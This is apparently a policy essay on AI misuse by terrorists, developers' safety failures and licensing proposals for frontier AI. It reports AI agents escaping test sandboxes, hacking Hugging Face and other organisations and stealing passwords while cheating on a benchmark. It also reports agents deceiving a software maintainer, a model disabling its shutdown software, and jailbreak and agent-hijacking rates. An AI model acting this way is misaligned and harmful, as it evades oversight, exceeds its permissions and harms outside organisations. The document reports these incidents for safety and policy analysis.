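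A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometres. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code, reviewing it or doing research. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

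Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. The uplift may still have been considerable, since writing guidance software takes specialised engineers whom such a group would struggle to recruit. Banning the accounts did not remove all of that uplift, because the group had already built simulation software that runs offline.

Other evidence comes from people who took part in attacks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, plan tactics, study failed attacks and improve its security. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told her. "AI gives you accuracy." According to dexteringram's *The handler was the app*, the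 researcher is Antonia Juelich, and her Cambridge study draws on 57 interviews and also covers a rival faction.

These interviews are valuable because they don't depend on any AI company's records. But they rely on memory, sometimes of events several years earlier, and the interviewees couldn't know how the attacks would have gone without AI. One commander asked a chatbot how his riders could jump the trenches around military bases on motorcycles. Mechanics then tuned the engines, and the riders practised on their own trenches until they could clear them. They took a base, but the practice may have contributed more than the chatbot.

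Tests of what models will tell a would-be terrorist are more systematic but have a different weakness. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported what happened when its investigators asked four chatbots to plan terrorist attacks. None of the four (Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini) failed to supply workable plans. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of such requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The standard is strict, since a model fails if it gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A small Llama model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after someone removed its safeguards.

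Tech Against Terrorism says its test shows only what a model will disclose, not whether anyone could use the answer to carry out an attack, according to CBS News. In an earlier round of its tests, about a third of the answers from 27 leading models gave an attacker "usable uplift", according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). This is a looser sense of uplift, because a usable answer adds little if the attacker could have found the same information in a library. The organisation has also collected more than 30 public cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, though the deaths might have happened without AI.

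Some terrorism researchers remain sceptical. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the feared uses are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible, reliable and adaptable technology over highly sophisticated innovations. The historical point is sound, but it doesn't count against chatbots, which are cheap and accessible despite the sophisticated technology behind them. They are unreliable, though, and a bomb-maker who follows a wrong answer could be killed. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". This fits the Boko Haram interviews, which describe many modest improvements and no mass-casualty attack that only AI made possible.

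### Predicting the first major attack

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, including Juelich. The paper makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack that AI enables, and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it.

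In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper expects the attackers in a major event to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, because a closed model with every available layer of protection is hard to misuse consistently. An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, thresholds that also appear in some AI laws. He thinks the risks will be credible within months or a year or two, if they aren't already. No major biological or chemical incident had occurred by the time of the article, though he mentioned an attack in India in which people had consulted models about making substances such as ricin.

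In principle, a major attack using a well-protected closed model would refute the prediction about the model. But after an attack, people will be inclined to call whatever safeguards failed "poor", and then no closed model could count against the prediction unless someone had rated its safeguards in advance. Investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers used, which may be impossible if it ran on a computer that they destroyed. The word "terrorism" also excludes some of the most likely disasters, since a ransomware attack purely for profit would not normally qualify even if it cost several billion dollars.

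Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by about six months, so Casper thought that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. This forecast is easier to check, because AISI or another tester could run the models on the same networks.

It will be harder to learn what people do with such a model. Most of the known cases come from developers' reports about their own services, and Anthropic supplies a large share of them. Anthropic chooses which cases to publish and says they are the most notable, not typical. It has reasons to present itself as vigilant, and a frightening case also advertises its models' capabilities. To its knowledge, its report on biological misuse was the first by any private company, so the lack of such cases from its competitors may mean only that they haven't published any.

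Even a candid developer sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can read the requests for a propaganda campaign but has to rely on outside research to learn whether anybody believed the result. When an operator runs a downloaded model, no developer sees even the requests. A Chinese military researcher building software to select air-defence targets, some of them in Taiwan, used Claude alongside a model on his institute's internal network. Anthropic saw the work he did with Claude and banned the accounts. He still has the other model, and nobody outside that network can see what he asks it.

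CBS News reported that in late 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files that uploaders advertised as uncensored or free of safeguards. Many of the people who download them are probably curious or tired of refusals. The few who mean harm are discovered only if the police seize their computers, an accomplice talks, or someone like Juelich finds and questions them afterwards.

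## Where developers fail at safety without meaning harm

A malicious actor can do more with a poorly protected model, and a developer can protect a model poorly without meaning harm. Some developers lack the money or staff for safety work, while others have both but don't do it. In 2026, some of the best-funded developers also caused break-ins during tests meant to make their models safer.

### What safety work takes

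A careful developer tests its model for dangerous abilities and has outsiders try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds filters, and monitors use after release. It also protects the weights and keeps the ability to withdraw the model.

The expensive part of testing for dangerous abilities is providing a safe place to run the test. The run itself is cheap, and AISI put a full-length run of its simulated network attack at under $100. But testers switch off a model's filters to find out the most it can do, so they handle a more dangerous model than any customer will get. They need a computer environment the model cannot escape and staff who notice if it tries.

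Red-teaming takes mostly labour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its filters against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Against the older filters, they found four that drew answers to every test question with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and each took 27 hours to find on average. Against the newest filters, more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced none that worked fully. That is about a year's work for one employee, which is negligible for a frontier company but a fifth of the annual labour of a five-person start-up. The result also depends on who attacks. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the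 filters, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows what can happen when a developer doesn't do this work, or doesn't act on it. In *Security Stress Test*, published by FAR.AI, the model refused every direct harmful request, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged, so DeepSeek could have found the weakness by having one person try it on the new model.

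Filters used to be expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described filters that added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and made it refuse another 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic says the next version adds about 1% to the cost. Much of the saving comes from reusing numbers the model already computes while it answers. A simple program checks these numbers in every conversation and passes only suspicious cases to a larger filter.

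The 1% figure fits the paper's results. Cunningham and colleagues' first redesign cost about 50% more than the old filters, which brought it to about 36% of the model's own running cost. The final version was more than 40 times cheaper than that redesign, or just under 1% of the model's running cost. It flags about 500 conversations per million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million before. But building it took expertise, and the paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic.

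Monitoring needs people who can tell a dangerous pattern from a harmless one and who have the authority to intervene. Without them, a provider is unlikely to notice a customer who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) could not assess the cost of protecting weights, because companies rarely disclose what they spend. A developer whose weight security is too low on RAND's scale for the thieves it faces may lose control of the model altogether.

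Withdrawing a hosted model takes little more than a decision by its developer, though an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its release. When no government steps in, someone in the company must be free to decide to withdraw a model. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

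### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results of 19 sets of tests comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

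CAISI also tested the models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, and tried to hijack them with planted instructions. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI, an American agency, was judging competitors of American companies. President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". These are reasons to look for confirmation from other sources, but CAISI has not found every Chinese model bad.

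CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 overtly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on it. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build working attacks with no stated malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models. It seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound criminal, so it will stop few attackers who word their requests carefully.

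The method favoured the American models in one respect. For these tests, CAISI used them through cloud services, with the filters that ordinary customers meet, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai's own service may have. This set-up is suitable for predicting what someone who downloads the model will get, but not for comparing how the two countries' companies run their services. CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on the ease of misuse because people who download the model can remove its refusals.

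Evaluators outside the American government have found similar weaknesses, including Britain's AISI, a partner in the July test of Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts despite its safeguards. The agencies published this four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

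A Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October without funding or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems on several tests. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when testers told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

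Chinese developers also publish little about their safety testing. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results published by launch. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, and the count presumably includes many minor versions, since it averages 95 releases per company. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

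### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts gave the grades, though not every expert graded every area. They graded companies against fixed standards rather than ranking them against each other, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

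| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | F |
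| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The gap between the top three and bottom three companies is too large to be an artifact of the grading method, but small differences in grades mean little. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing gets a bad grade, and the institute has to assume that official reports are true. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with a campaign more than the safety of the company's products.

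### Lack of means and lack of will

The price of a safeguard helps show why a developer lacks it. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model may be unable to build filters like Anthropic's. A company that trains highly capable models can pay for a year of red-teaming and an extra 1% in running costs, so if it goes without these safeguards, it has probably chosen to.

A developer's wealth doesn't reliably predict its grade in the table. Z.ai got a C- for current harms and Meta got a D-, even though Z.ai's revenue was a tiny fraction of Meta's ($105 million in 2025, according to CAISI). DeepSeek's improvement within a single generation of models also suggests that it could have fixed some of its earlier failings sooner.

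xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest example of a rich firm failing at safety. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X had xAI's chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted in public. One of xAI's early responses was to limit the image tool on X to paying subscribers, which made abuse less common but still possible. Several governments opened investigations or blocked the chatbot.

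Developers of image tools had known for years that people would use them to undress strangers in photos, and refusing such requests requires no scientific advance. The scandal also fits a longer pattern at xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already given the company an F for current harms. By the summer, the institute could find no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and xAI had failed to answer its questionnaire for the first time since the first edition.

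The top-ranked companies have the resources for safety work, but they too have become less committed to it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models come close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, as one would expect in a race.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, even though the company has money, a large technical staff and one of the three best grades for risk assessment.

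The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it with the filters off, in an environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Many agents stopped trying to solve their tasks and looked for the answers, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face. They exchanged information on an improvised message board, where 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

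Warning signs had appeared two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in training was given a task that needed files it could not reach, and it tried to break through its restrictions. By 26 May other agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around then. On-call staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

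Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved, and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the passwords. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and four days later stopped all training and use of the research model.

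OpenAI's resources clearly helped. Its tools raised alerts before the break-in, and its records were good enough to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done. But 22 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the one that led to the discovery, and more money would not have shortened that delay unless somebody had also decided to stop the test. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends) had failed as much as security. In training, some agents had earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, which reinforced the habit.

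The servers were compromised, but there is no sign of malice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have caught the attack. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its commercial models cut their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about customers' use of those products, but less so about tests, which have to run without some of those safeguards.

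The public knows all this mainly from OpenAI's 37-page report, and there are few other sources on the warning signs. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, wrote a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decisions in May and June that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats as missed chances to prevent the attack.

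### The same failure elsewhere

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been set up wrongly and that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

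AISI, which evaluates other people's models, had the same problem. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking task, agents acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent used false identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. AISI believes no real harm resulted.

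AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the filters, had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and did not monitor the test as it ran. The task was almost impossible, as many of the ExploitGym tasks were. AISI sells no models and has no rivals, so neither greed nor a race to release explains the mistake. Its staff did not expect the agents to go so far, although OpenAI had disclosed its own incident a week before AISI noticed the data transfers.

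Chinese developers have reported nothing comparable. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* examines their technical papers and finds agents that misused network access they already had and sometimes crashed internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or attacked an outsider. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so the public record can't show whether Chinese laboratories contain their agents better or publish less.

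### Well equipped for which model

Whether a developer is well equipped depends on the model it has to contain. A start-up with a much weaker model might have run an equally careless test, with no filters and poor supervision, without harming anyone outside the company. A threat model that sorts developers by resources does not account for this, and would class OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as safe. Money pays for isolated test environments, investigators and long public reports, but also for the training that made OpenAI's agents persistent and cooperative enough to require those measures.

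Resources still matter, and will matter more as these abilities spread. OpenAI received alerts, though it misjudged the early ones. A developer with the same model but no security staff might have learned of the attack only from the police, or not at all. If open-weight models stay only months behind the frontier in hacking, small developers will soon be training and testing agents about as capable as those of July 2026, often on rented servers with nobody on call at night.

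The incidents also happened during internal use, which many safety measures don't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to the developer, so checks on customers would have made no difference. Requiring models to pass tests before release would not have helped either, because the attack took place during such tests and the main model was never meant for release. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute had already advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before using it widely.

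Outsiders need to know about such failures to protect themselves, but no comprehensive US federal rule requires developers to disclose them. OpenAI disclosed its role after Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had matching evidence. If the next victim doesn't notice an intrusion, the developer will be free not to disclose it.

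## Licensing developers of capable models

A licence is permission from a public authority that a developer must have to train, release or host a model. Hugging Face learned of the July break-in only because it noticed the intruders itself. Under a licensing system, OpenAI would have needed a regulator's permission to develop the model that led the attack, and could have lost that permission for hiding what happened. Microsoft and Sam Altman called for licensing in 2023. As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal licence, and only some of the proposals in Congress would create one.

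### From training run to withdrawal

In its 2023 blueprint, Microsoft listed the requirements a developer should have to meet for a licence to develop or deploy a highly capable model. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty colleagues, some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed similar duties in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They treated licences as one way to enforce these duties and the power to punish violations as another.

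Before training a model that will exceed a legal threshold, the developer notifies the regulator. This would put a small firm that has never tested a model for dangerous abilities in contact with people who have, early enough for the firm to change its plans. A malicious developer would not report its training run, so notice helps against it only indirectly. When honest developers report their runs, an unreported one stands out, provided that someone else, such as the data centre, can see it.

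The developer then assesses the risks and looks for dangerous or unexpected abilities. This step is meant for developers who underestimate the safety problems, but an unskilled developer may do the assessment poorly and a malicious one may falsify it. Both proposals therefore add tests by outsiders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was vulnerable to a jailbreak already published for its predecessor, would probably have failed such a test. A malicious developer could still submit a safe version of its model for testing and use a different one.

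Next, the regulator decides whether and how the developer may release the model. Microsoft wanted the release conditions to depend on the assessed risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the risk that remained. A regulator could, for example, allow hosted access but forbid the developer to publish the weights. This step would do the most to keep capable models from malicious users, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. It would not stop a developer that keeps its model and uses it to cause harm, and it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. To cover such cases, a licence has to apply to development and internal use as well as release.

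After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and whether its safeguards work. A small developer may have nobody to do this. A licence can force it to hire someone or close, which protects the public but doesn't make the developer more competent. Altman's proposal to the Senate would also let the regulator revoke the licence. Revocation can end public access to a hosted model within hours, but if the developer has published the weights, it punishes the developer and leaves the model in circulation.

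### Where to draw the line

Microsoft wanted to license only a small number of very advanced models. Legislators can identify such models by the computation used to train them, their capabilities, or the size of their developer.

Computation is the easiest threshold to apply in advance, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Microsoft called it a workable but imperfect stand-in for a model's ability, and recommended starting with it but moving to a threshold based on ability "in short order". More than three years later, American legislators still rely on computation. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used the same number in their *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026.

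If a licensing threshold is a fixed number of training operations, increasingly capable models fall below it as training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10²⁵. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ is enough. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the open-weight models that AISI ran in its simulated attack on a company network, already falls outside both bills. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took less than half as many, which is roughly a tenth of the American threshold at most.

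The FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because it lets the responsible official raise the threshold but never lower it. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since they will let more companies train models using 10²⁶ operations after such models are no longer remarkable. But the bill also directs the official to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

A threshold based on ability would cover a capable model trained with little computation, but nobody can apply it until the model exists. S. 5616 used computation to determine which models a new office in the Commerce Department could review, and ability to determine the result. The office would first have established a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without the model. It would then have assessed uplift, meaning how much the model added.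 Uplift is the right thing to measure, but it is hard to measure in the 90 days that the bill allowed. Even the randomised trial with 153 novices left it very uncertain.

Definitions based on ability can also cover too much. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria in the bill, including the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. If that criterion alone were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would already count as superintelligent.

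A company's size is easy to check from its accounts, and a size threshold exempts students and start-ups. But a company's revenue is only loosely related to what its model can do.

### The law and the bills in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on the model and to notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as examples of what the FRONTIER Act would displace.

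The leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It therefore has the weakness that Microsoft saw in voluntary standards in 2023.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that check developers, rather than the developers. Its duties come in three tiers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it deploys the model and notify the Commerce Department of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours.

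The second tier covers developers that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and file a statement naming their main owners. A developer in this tier could not train or run a frontier model without a current statement. This resembles a licence, except that the bill gives the department no power to refuse the filing. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1% of the average yearly spending on AI development by a company that barely meets the $1 billion threshold.

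The top tier consists of developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including those for models used internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

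The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

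The FRONTIER Act differs from licensing mainly in who bears the burden of proof. An applicant for a licence has to show that its model is safe enough, while a Secretary who issues an emergency order under the Act has to show that the model is dangerous. This matters most for a new model, because there may not be enough evidence to show either, in which case the Act would allow the model on the market and a licensing requirement would not.

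It is also unclear how much sooner the bill would have revealed the Hugging Face attack. The bill makes "loss of control" a reportable incident but doesn't define it. If the term includes agents that escape a sealed test and reach the internet, OpenAI might have had to report in late May, when one of its teams noticed some of this. But if the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the company understands what its agents have done, the deadline would have come after Hugging Face's own announcement.

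S. 5616, a Senate bill from 2024, was closer to a licence. A developer would have had to evaluate its model with a test designed by the government and submit the results before release. A new office could then have reviewed the model and prohibited its release, and anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. This power was strictly a veto rather than a licence, because the bill itself didn't require developers to wait for an answer, though later regulations might have. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a model above the threshold, however small the company. It lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

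The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, includes a true licence. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and that its secretary could redefine "advanced" as the technology changed. Laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their systems and data centres. The worst offenders could get 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Work on advanced AI would stop until the department was running.

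Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would license companies instead of models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the proposal, which is still an outline rather than a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years, which is a long time in this field, but high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The outline doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a start-up that sells a harmless chatbot would need a charter.

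Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside review. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk about as large as that specified in the FRONTIER Act, and only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington to halt it. Requiring a court order protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but a court may be slow to act during an attack.

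Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September, before any text was public, that the bill would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge those decisions in court.

The European Union's AI Act imposes nearly all the requirements of a licence, but developers don't need permission. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can extend these duties to models below the threshold. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and to have a model restricted or withdrawn. The duties don't depend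 on revenue, so a small company above the threshold has the same basic duties as Google.

China's rules are closer to a true licence. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register the service. In practice, it can't launch the service until the authorities accept the registration. But the requirement covers services within China, not model weights, and much of the assessment is about political content. The rules didn't prevent DeepSeek from publishing models with weak safeguards.

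| Measure | Whom it covers | Permission before release | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (lapsed) | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model above 10²⁶ operations that people in the US can use | No, but the office could prohibit release | Prohibition after a review of up to 90 days |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for large and very large ones | No | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary |
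| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (introduced) | Developers of "advanced" AI, as a new department defines it | Yes, a permit even to develop | Refusal of a permit; permanent ban on superintelligence |
| National AI Charter Act (outline) | All "AI companies", which it does not define | Yes, for the company and for high-risk systems | Shutdown on a federal inspector's order |
| Anthropic's draft (private) | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research, going by its June framework | No | Order from a federal judge |
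| California and New York laws | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | No | Mainly fines |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | No | Restriction or withdrawal |
| China's measures (in force) | Public services that could influence opinion | In practice yes, for the service | Refusal or suspension of the service |

The American proposals may change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. AP found no consensus on what a final law should contain, and Trump remains hostile to anything that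 could slow the industry.

### The small developers that size thresholds exempt

The threat model includes developers that lack the money and skill to make their models safe, but several of these measures exempt small companies. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million threshold in California's law and Anthropic's framework. Its GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and anyone can download it. Even if Z.ai were an American company, Anthropic's framework wouldn't apply to it unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

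The FRONTIER Act has a different gap, because its upper tiers apply only to developers with both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would not need a safety framework or an auditor. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory, because either high revenue or high spending is enough.

Supporters of size thresholds can reply that a developer's size indicates how capable its models are. Only rich companies can afford to train at the frontier, so their models will be the first to have any dangerous new ability, and smaller firms shouldn't have to pay for controls on models that can't do much harm. The earlier worked example supports this, because when only the five leading firms had dangerous models, halving their risk lowered the total far more than halving the small developers' risk. Events in 2026 also support it, since OpenAI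 and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations during tests, are both well above every size threshold in these proposals.

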